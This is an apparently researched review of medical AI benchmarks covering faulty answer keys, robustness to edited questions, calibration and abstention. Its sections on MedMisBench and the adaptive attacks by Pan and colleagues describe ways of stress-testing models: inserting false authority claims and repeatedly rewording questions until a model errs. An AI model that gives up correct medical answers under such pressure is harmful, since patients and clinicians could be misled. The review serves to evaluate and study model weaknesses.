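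Excluding the flawed questions under the strict rule raised Med-Gemini's score only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that the model had matched the recorded answer on most of them. Its errors on the excluded questions made up about 1.3% of the whole test. Even if all of those errors had been on the 2.9% of questions with suspect keys, Med-Gemini would still have given the answer that the physicians rejected on more than half of those questions.

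The physicians may have been wrong about these keys, or Med-Gemini may have learned how exam writers think from MedQA's training questions, which were part of its fine-tuning. It also searched the web during the test and could have found the recorded answers. Matching a faulty key raises a model's score even though the answer is medically wrong. The perfect MedQA score that OpenEvidence reported for its Darwin model is therefore puzzling. If Darwin took the standard test with its original answers, it matched all of the roughly 37 keys that physicians considered wrong.

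### The questions that every model missed

Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for faulty answer keys, by finding questions that every model missed. All twelve models in their main comparison missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions: 48 from MedMCQA, 42 from PubMedQA, 12 from MedQA and 5 from MedBullets. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the key.

Chance cannot explain so much agreement. If each model had picked at random among the wrong options, eight or more would have agreed on about 6% of the four-option questions and 39% of the PubMedQA questions, or roughly 20 of the 107. The models were responding to something in the questions, but they may have agreed either because the key is wrong or because they share a misconception.

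To separate the two, Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys. It reviewed the 107 questions along with 445 on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly. It did not know which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude had questioned, and the objection stood only if the defence failed.

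| Questions audited | Keys questioned | Wrong | Outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 missed by all twelve models | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| 445 on which the leading models disagreed | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| 60 answered correctly by all twelve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit cast doubt on 65 of the 107 keys but classed only 19 as wrong or outdated. In the other 46 cases, the question is flawed and the recorded answer might be acceptable. One missed question refers to a figure that the dataset does not include. In another, two of the options are cut short, and all twelve models chose to assess the patient and call for help, whereas the keyed answer is to check the pulse.

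An audit of this kind can also miss errors. If the answer key has a wrong answer that is common on the web, all the models may have learned it, and the question would then be counted among those they solved. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked only 60 of the 1,448 questions in that group.

### Yes, maybe and out of date

Many of the PubMedQA questions that every model missed depend on the distinction between "yes" and "maybe". One asks whether assessing the small follicles in a woman's ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than her age and hormone level do. The recorded answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". A study can favour one predictor while leaving some doubt, and the labels don't define how much doubt makes the answer "maybe".

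The wording of a title can add to the problem. Another question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of how well people manage everyday activities, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke when used "alone". The answer in the key is "yes", but every model answered "no". More medical knowledge would not necessarily settle either case, because the recorded answer reflects one reading of one paper.

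Exam answer keys can also become outdated as medical advice changes. If a new guideline lowers the age at which screening should start, a model that gives the new age would be marked wrong on an old question, while one that had memorised the old key would be marked right. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* gives possibly outdated answers as one of its reasons for having physicians review MedQA.

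The available counts suggest that outdated answers are a small part of the problem so far. Claude Opus 5.5 classified only three of the 612 keys it audited as outdated. Medical students who reviewed the questions for Shao and colleagues' benchmark removed 21. Five of these had answers that contradicted current guidelines, five gave too little clinical context and eleven were clinically irrelevant.

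### When models share the same mistake

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On four-option questions, two wrong models choosing at random would agree a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions.

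Near-total agreement among models on an answer that differs from the key is a better sign that the key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and found seven on which at least 36 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But for most of the questions that every model got wrong, whether or not they chose the same answer, the key was right. Nananukul and Kejriwal's threshold of eight models out of twelve is much lower, so it will also flag more questions where the key is right and the models share a mistake.

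Nananukul and Kejriwal's auditor is a language model too, and may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking. It also preferred the shared answer on 45 of the 94 questions that had one, which could mean either that the key is wrong or that the auditor made the same mistake. The two researchers do not treat the questions as confirmed errors and recommend that clinicians review them.

They nevertheless put the highest attainable score about 3.5 points below 100%, because no model answered the 107 questions correctly. That limit applies only to the models they tested. The audit upheld the keys for 42 of those questions, which a better model could still answer correctly. Removing all 125 questions with disputed keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two DeepSeek models that had been tied. Faulty keys therefore matter more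 for judging how close a model is to perfect than for deciding which of two models with very different scores is better. Correcting a few answers could still change the order of the four leading models.

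## Do correct answers survive changes to the question?

If a model answers a question correctly by applying medical knowledge, it should also answer an edited version correctly. Researchers test this by editing benchmark questions that models usually get right and comparing the answers before and after. Editing also reduces the advantage of memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original question and answer has not seen the edited version.

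What counts as a failure depends on the edit. In the MedQA question about the man with pain on urinating, whose urine contains white blood cells but grows nothing in culture, the correct answer is chlamydia. Leaving out his insulin pump should not change that, nor should replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name, such as acetaminophen with Tylenol. If the culture had grown a different bacterium, however, the best answer would probably change, and a model that still chose chlamydia would be wrong. An editor could also add a false sentence, for instance that guidelines rule out chlamydia in men who use condoms. The answer would still be chlamydia, but the model would have to reject part of its prompt to reach it.

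### Replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the edited questions, and the team kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions, with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought but gave no worked examples.

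| Model | Right answers, original (of 68) | Right answers, edited (of 68) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The figures in the three middle rows are uncertain because the paper's results table and text disagree. The rows use the table's figures, but the text gives drops of 23 questions for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o. In news coverage, The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* uses the table's figures, while PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* uses the text's.

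The paper's text also describes the falls in accuracy as numbers of incorrect answers. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* repeats the mistake, reporting that DeepSeek got six questions wrong and Llama 26, when they got 11 and 39 of the edited questions wrong.

Bedi and colleagues call even the two smallest falls statistically significant. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where a model's result changed. In the exact form of the test, DeepSeek's fall of six correct answers is significant only if six right answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right. The published confidence intervals also seem to come from a different set of questions, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68. These problems don't matter much for the larger falls.

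### Pattern matching or a harder question?

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. On this view, a lower score on the edited version suggests pattern matching, meaning reliance on familiar combinations of questions and answers. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) repeats the premise that both versions require the same reasoning.

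That premise is doubtful. To answer the original question, a model only has to decide which option is best. For the edited one, it has to decide that none of the three remaining options is good enough. Suppose someone who really knows medicine can correctly reject any single wrong option 90% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of rejecting all three is

$$0.9^3 = 0.73.$$

The same person could score much higher on the original question, where a doubtful option loses to a clearly better one.

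Removing the best answer often seems to make a question ambiguous. In 32 of the 100 questions, the clinician did not accept "None of the other answers" as correct, presumably because one of the remaining options had become acceptable. The paper mentions only one clinician, who may have missed other ambiguous questions among the 68 that passed. Six of these could explain all of DeepSeek's drop, but less than a quarter of Llama's.

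Models may also avoid catch-all options. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" in questions that were missing a necessary image, and accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. Ruling out one of five options would raise the score from blind guessing by 5 points, so the models seem to have ignored "Unknown". The same habit would lower accuracy on questions where the catch-all is the right answer. Adding "None of the other answers" as an extra wrong option would help to measure it.

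The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how much harder the edited questions are for doctors than the originals. Its results are therefore good evidence that several widely used models often failed to notice when no listed answer was right, but much weaker evidence that they were not reasoning. Failing to notice this could matter in a clinic, for example if a doctor asks a model to choose between three diagnoses and the patient has a fourth. Bedi and colleagues also infer that such models would be unreliable with unfamiliar patients, but the study did not test this because it changed only the answer options and not the patient's case.

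### Do newer models still fail?

Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025 on models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the results may be out of date. Accuracy fell much less for the two reasoning models than for the other four, which suggests that later models trained to reason could do better still.

The consistency tests by Cocchieri and colleagues included a later model, GPT-5-mini. It missed the "None of the provided options" version of about one in five questions that it had answered correctly in all six other versions. For MedGemma 4B, the figure was 87%. Again, a remaining option may have been defensible in some of the missed questions. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

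### Adding a false medical statement

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with a different edit, adding false medical statements to 10,932 questions, including 3,112 from MedQA and 3,986 from MedMCQA. A language model first filtered out questions for which no plausible false statement would fit. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one sentence for each answer option, true for the right option and misleading for the others. In the main test, the model being tested saw the question with one false sentence supporting a wrong option. In one example, a false cut-off attributed to an authority led a model to abandon the correct treatment for a melanoma.

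The team tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning, for 11 configurations in total. Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% with the false sentence. The table gives the results for three leading commercial models at their higher reasoning level. The last column is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | MedQA, before and after (%) | MedMCQA, before and after (%) | All questions, before and after (%) | Flip rate, all questions (%) |
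|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2 → 70.2 | 80.8 → 44.4 | 81.3 → 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8 → 54.7 | 74.7 → 42.1 | 75.6 → 47.5 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 → 33.7 | 78.4 → 25.9 | 83.5 → 29.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of 11 configurations | 79.5 → 46.6 | 69.2 → 33.3 | 71.1 → 38.0 | 51.5 |

The flip rate and the fall in accuracy measure different things. If $A$ is the original accuracy, $F$ the flip rate and $G$ the share of initially wrong answers that became right, accuracy after the edit is

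$$A(1-F) + (1-A)G.$$

For GPT-5.4, the first term is 0.813 × 0.639, or 52.0%. Its actual score was 53.0%, so wrong answers that became right added only about one point.

Some of the weaker models may have had trouble with the test itself. MedGemma 27B scored 55.7% on the unedited MedQA questions, compared with 86.2% in its developers' tests. But the commercial models alone showed a similar drop, with their eight configurations falling from an average of 77.2% to 42.3%. On average, 45.4% of initially right answers changed to the option that the false sentence supported, which accounts for most of the 51.5% flip rate.

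GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about two points of each other on the original questions, but Gemini's flip rate was 29 points higher. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the false sentences for a sample of 600 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.0%. This suggests that its high flip rate was not due to another Gemini model having written the first versions.

### Irrelevant details and false rules

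The false sentences differed in content and stated source. Some gave no source, while others presented the claim as the patient's belief or attributed it to an authority, such as a guideline, a discharge note or a senior doctor. The table gives the flip rates for the same three configurations.

| Added statement | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By source** | | | |
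| No source | 55.1 | 58.2 | 84.6 |
| Patient | 6.0 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| Authority | 47.1 | 49.6 | 94.1 |
| **By content** | | | |
| Irrelevant or exaggerated detail | 8.1 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| False cut-off or reference value | 48.2 | 52.0 | 74.0 |
| False contraindication or exception | 47.1 | 50.7 | 79.9 |

Irrelevant details misled the models least. The models were much more likely to give up a correct answer when the sentence changed a medical rule. Irrelevant details are also the closest these tests come to an edit that should make no difference, but the sentences containing them still pushed the model towards a wrong option. A neutral detail, such as the patient's job, might mislead the models even less.

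Zhou and colleagues single out claims attributed to an authority as the most damaging, which holds on average and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their answers more often when the claim had no source.

### Is it wrong to believe the question?

Exam candidates normally accept the information in a question as true. If a question describes a drug as unsafe for the patient, it is sensible to choose another, even if the claim would be surprising in real life. The models may have been following that convention, which would also explain why they resisted claims attributed to patients, since a patient can be mistaken without making the question itself unreliable.

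Some of the added statements may have changed the right answer. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of 89 questions and judged that the recorded answer was still correct in 84.3% of them and that the added claim was clearly false in 73.0%. For example, a claim about a hospital's protocol is hard to dismiss from general knowledge because hospitals can have their own protocols.

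These problems do not explain most of the effect. The recorded answer no longer clearly held in about 16% of the questions. Even if all of those had flipped for that reason, most of the 51.5% flip rate would remain. Warning three of the models that the added context might be false, outdated or irrelevant lowered the flip rate by only 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points.

Including the sentences for all the options in the prompt, with the true one among them, worked much better. The flip rate fell to 4.2% for GPT-5.4, 6.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a true sentence supporting the right answer can give that answer away, so this partly measures whether the models recognise good evidence. Web search also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, cutting its flip rate from 81.5% to 16.1% on a small set of very hard questions, though that comparison rests on only about 30 initially right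 answers.

More reasoning did not reliably lower the flip rate. GPT-5.4's fell from 39.6% to 36.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.7% to 65.0%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though its accuracy on the original questions improved from 71.0% to 77.6%. A model can use extra reasoning to work out the consequences of a false premise as well as to check whether it is true.

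The panel also reviewed the models' responses to the same 89 questions. In 34 cases (38.2%), at least one reviewer judged that the model had answered wrongly, relied on the false claim and created a risk of serious harm. The figure falls to 20.2% if both reviewers must agree wherever a response had two. Neither figure estimates the share of all answers that would be dangerous, because at least 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a much higher proportion than the flip rates would produce in a random sample.

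### Tests that adapt to the model

Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same edited questions. Pan, Jian and colleagues instead used a language model to keep changing a question until the tested model got it wrong (*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, 2025; published in *Nature Health* in 2026).

In the first test, 16 models had a median score of 86% on unmodified MedQA questions. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered the median to 80%. Four reasoning models still scored above 90%, while the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%. All later tests included this instruction.

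For each model, the team then sampled 100 questions that it had answered correctly. The attacker had up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer. It could see the model's earlier replies and choose or combine six kinds of change:

- negating an answer
- inverting the question, for example by asking which option is not the treatment
- adding more wrong options
- adding a distracting story
- adding a cue that invites a biased judgement
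- adding a physiologically impossible detail

The models eventually gave a wrong answer to 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The paper calls this figure a median in one place and a mean in another, but its rates of 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open-source ones fit a median better. The most resistant model, o4-mini, gave wrong answers to 69%.

The 94% measures how often a persistent attacker can find some version that the model gets wrong, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewording would change an answer. If each round independently flipped 43% of the answers that were still right, five rounds would flip

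$$1-(1-0.43)^5 = 0.94,$$

or 94%. Most models failed within one to three rounds, so the real rate per round was probably higher. Asking the unmodified question five times would be a useful comparison, because some answers might change without any attack.

Several of the changes also make the question harder or alter what counts as a right answer. Inverting the question caused errors most often, 60% of the time on average. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign of surface-level pattern matching. But if only one of four options is the right treatment, the other three are all correct answers to the inverted question. A model told that more than one option can be correct would presumably have to name all three, which is a stricter test than choosing one letter.

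It is less clear how well the cues for biased judgement worked. In their results, Pan and colleagues describe them as highly effective on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but in their discussion they call such attacks ineffective on MedQA.

The team also attacked the six best models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench. They designed each attack to make the model fail a marking criterion it had initially met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average, so the weakness is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

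The study shows that high scores on fixed medical exams give little indication of how a model will respond when someone keeps pushing it towards an error. MCML (2026), a Munich research centre whose members led the study, calls those scores "an illusion" in its summary. That goes too far, because the models did answer the original questions correctly.

### Removing or replacing an image

The stress tests by Gu and colleagues, later published in *Nature Medicine*, mainly use questions that combine text with a medical image. They show how a model can answer correctly without using the evidence it is meant to interpret, but they do not directly measure performance on MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA, whose questions contain only text.

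Removing the images from questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6%. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. The written case may contain enough information to answer many of the *JAMA* questions without the images, so the small loss is not necessarily a fault in the model.

The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% expected from blind guessing. The model may have memorised the questions, or it may have used clues in the answer options. When the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, so the original wrong options must have helped the model guess. With the image, the same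 replacement raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, which the team interpret as reliance on learned links between images and answers. They acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. The written case also stayed the same, so any details that favoured the original diagnosis would have counted against the new one. GPT-5 still chose the new answer about half the time, so it sometimes used the image.

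## Can a model tell when its answer is likely to be wrong?

Qwen 3.7 Plus, a joint leader on MedQA, scored 94.7%, getting 68 of the 1,273 questions wrong, but that score does not show which answers are wrong. A doctor relying on the model would have to check every answer or accept about one mistake in nineteen. If the model gave a confidence figure with each answer, and low figures marked the likely mistakes, the doctor could check only those answers.

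### Calibration and selective answering

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

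where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gives one of two confidence levels each time.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The model is overconfident in both bins, but its confidence is still useful for selective answering, which means accepting only the answers above a chosen confidence level and passing the rest to a person. Accepting only the answers in the first bin raises accuracy from 65% to 80% but leaves half the questions for a person to answer.

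A second model might also get 13 of the 20 right but report 65% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, often with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.66 and the second has 0.5, which is no better than chance.

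### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues asked nine models to answer 2,522 MedQA questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). Typical confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, which got about 40% of the questions wrong.

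The team also recorded the token probability, the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. Token probability separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.87 with token probability and 0.70 with stated confidence. For Phi-3-Mini, the weakest model, the figures were 0.71 and 0.51.

GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers whose token probability was above the best cut-off and 66% of those below it. The published rates imply that about 72% of the answers were above the cut-off, so a person would have had to check the other 28%. These results slightly overstate how well the method works because the team chose the cut-off using the same questions. The cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a token probability of 95% would have counted as doubtful. The token probability is therefore better for ranking answers than as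 a literal estimate of the chance that each is right.

Newer models state their confidence more accurately. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered with an explanation, then rated its certainty in response to a second prompt.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE of stated confidence |
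|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, so a more accurate model does not always have more trustworthy confidence. A low expected calibration error (ECE) also does not show that a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. If GPT-5 had stated 95% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been only about 0.04, but its confidence would not have distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones.

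The small samples could also have raised the ECEs, which are averages over specialties with 100 questions each. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time, with its answers spread evenly over four bins, would have an ECE of about 0.05 on 100 questions by chance alone. Differences between the middle models in the table therefore mean little.

ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an ECE of 0.10 does not necessarily translate into confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write. A model that was always right but reported only 90% confidence would also have an ECE of 0.10.

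### Models that return a probability for every option

Some recent models do not write an answer at all. They read a case and a question with fixed options, then return a probability for each option in one step. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, call them System 1 models, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive judgement. (This is a different team from the one behind the 12-language comparison.)

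The team tested four such models zero-shot: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14, and Cloudflare's Clef and Clef-flash, which have open weights. The 86 public tasks contained 179,111 cases and included MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Other tasks involved radiology reports, triage notes and medical images. Each model received a one-sentence description of the input. To calculate ECE, the team sorted the answers into ten equal-width bins by the probability of each model's top option.

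| | Text tasks | Imaging tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median ECE, range over the four models | 0.05–0.07 | 0.11–0.17 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.76–0.83 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Accuracy, more confident half | 0.96–0.99 | 0.79–0.91 |

Selective answering greatly reduces errors on text questions. If a model is right 80% of the time overall and 97% of the time on the half of the questions where it is more confident, answering only that half produces 15 errors per 1,000 questions instead of 200. But clinicians then have to answer the other 500 questions, and the model would have been right on about 63% of those.

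Part of this gain may come from the mix of tasks. Some text tasks only require finding something stated in a radiology report, while others require recalling what a drug code stands for. Withholding the less confident half of answers may partly remove the hard tasks, so a hospital using a model for a single task could gain less. The 96% to 99% accuracy is also for text tasks as a group, so accuracy in the confident half of MedQA answers could be higher or lower.

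Yang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on MedQA, 0.87 to 0.93 on MedMCQA, and 0.79 to 0.84 on PubMedQA. These figures measure whether an option gets a higher probability when it is right than when it is wrong, not whether the model is less confident when its answer is wrong, so they are not comparable with GPT-4o's 0.87.

The paper describes confidence stated in words as poorly calibrated, which fits the models of 2024. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06, similar to the System 1 models' results on text. Settling which kind of confidence is better would require collecting both kinds from current models on the same questions.

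Some evidence suggests that training a model to return probabilities improves its calibration. Clef and Clef-flash are built on general models from the Qwen family, and the team compared them with those models' own probabilities for the same options. Median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 for Clef and 0.13 for its base model, and 0.12 for Clef-flash and 0.20 for its base model, with no clear difference in accuracy. But when the general models wrote out answers with their usual reasoning, they were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the System 1 versions.

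That trade-off matters because the best general models now reason before answering, and their token probabilities are often unavailable. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*, for this reason. A hospital using such a model may have to rely on its stated confidence alone.

### When none of the options is right

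In all these tests, the right answer was among the options. A model also needs to notice when no option is right or when the question cannot be answered. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Griot and colleagues tested this with MetaMedQA, an altered version of MedQA in which some questions have no correct option and others are unanswerable. They concluded that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, that reliable medical reasoning requires.

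*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) ran two OpenAI models on the 1,373 MetaMedQA questions and measured each ability separately.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

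GPT-5.5's stated confidence was much more informative than GPT-4.1 nano's, so the broad conclusion drawn in 2025 no longer fits the stronger models. But GPT-5.5 failed to detect about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions. Its expected calibration error almost exactly equals the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which can happen only if nearly all the miscalibration is in one direction, in this case overconfidence.

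*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenges, which describe complex real cases and ask what to do next. It varied the number of wrong options from one to three, or up to four on MedQA. In one condition, the right answer was among the options. In another, "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, and choosing it counted as correct abstention. Fifteen open-weight models answered 1,200 questions from each dataset, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400.

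The table shows the results with three distractors. The first figure in each pair is accuracy when the right answer is present, and the second is the rate of correct abstention when it is absent. Random guessing would score 25% in both conditions.

| Model | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | *JAMA* cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2 / 74.0 | 84.0 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 / 59.0 | 81.0 / 40.2 | 69.2 / 29.8 |
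| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1 / 41.3 | 73.8 / 21.6 | 67.2 / 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 / 24.3 | 63.1 / 22.7 | 58.7 / 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1 / 78.2 | 60.6 / 48.2 | 52.3 / 42.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.4 / 6.3 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 30.5 / 7.3 |
| Average of 17 models | 62.0 / 38.4 | 59.3 / 32.1 | 52.5 / 26.0 |

Guo and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the "humility deficit" and conclude that it grows with model size. This is broadly true within the Gemma family, but on MedQA GPT-5.2 has a deficit of 18 points, while the much smaller Gemma 3 1B has one of 23. They also state that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in their own results it had the highest rate on the *JAMA* cases and the second highest on MedQA.

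Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of correct abstention on MedQA, and it abstained correctly more often than it picked the right answer. This may only reflect a bias toward "None of the Above". That option never appeared alongside the right answer, so a model that always chose it would have abstained perfectly without losing any accuracy. A fuller test would also count how often a model abstains when it should have answered.

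More distractors made abstention harder. GPT-5.2's accuracy on MedQA fell from 95.5% with one distractor to 90.5% with four, while its abstention rate fell from 92.0% to 65.0%. Much of this drop is to be expected, although the paper interprets low abstention as active aversion to abstaining. As in the tests with "None of the other answers", the model has to reject every remaining option. If it rejected each option 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reject all four 72% of the time. Some remaining options may also have been acceptable, especially in the *JAMA* cases, where the second-best next step may still be reasonable.

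The wording of the abstention option also mattered. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 abstained about 51% of the time with "None of the Above", 25% with "I don't know" and 20% with "I need assistance". The three are not quite equivalent, because "None of the Above" implies ruling out every answer, which takes some knowledge. The results were more worrying when "None of the Above" and "I don't know" were both available. The 17 models chose a wrong option 52% of the time on MedQA and "I don't know" only 9% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on any dataset.

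Two other studies also found that models rarely abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from the choices and added the option "I abstain", which the prompt presented as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Models seldom chose it, even when the question was hidden.

Machcha and colleagues instead kept the right answer and deleted details needed to reach it. On MedQA and a private set of AMBOSS questions, this changed the models' uncertainty less than adding an option to abstain did. Larger models, worked examples and chain of thought brought little improvement. An extra option can spread a model's probability more thinly whatever the question, so the larger effect of the abstain option does not show that the models recognised what they didn't know. Their weak response to missing details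 is a clearer reason for concern, since patients often leave things out.

### Does calibration on exam questions hold for patients?

A model that is well calibrated on a benchmark may not be well calibrated in a clinic, because the mix of questions is different. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its 90%-confidence answers when the right diagnosis is among the options. If the right diagnosis is missing from the options in a fifth of real cases and the model stays just as confident, only 72% of those answers (0.8 × 0.9) will be right, so its confidence will be 18 points too high.

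Calibration varies within a single benchmark. In the MedMCQA study by Boie and colleagues, average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Calibration also worsened when Yang and colleagues moved from text to images. On imaging tasks, only about 80% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' most confident answers were correct. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* similarly reports that several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses in a test of 200 cases.

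The text tasks in the System 1 study included reports and notes about real patients, so its low ECE is more relevant than a result from exams alone. But that figure combines those tasks with exam questions, and the models were weaker at judgements such as emergency triage. All the datasets were public, so the models may also have trained on some of them. That could make them more accurate and more confident than they would be with a new patient's record.

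Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible options instead of a single answer. They used 30% of each benchmark to choose a probability cut-off so that the set would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on the other 70%. If the cut-off were 15%, for example, the set would include every option with at least that probability. A set with several options indicates doubt. Even this statistical guarantee applies only to new questions that resemble those used to choose the cut-off.

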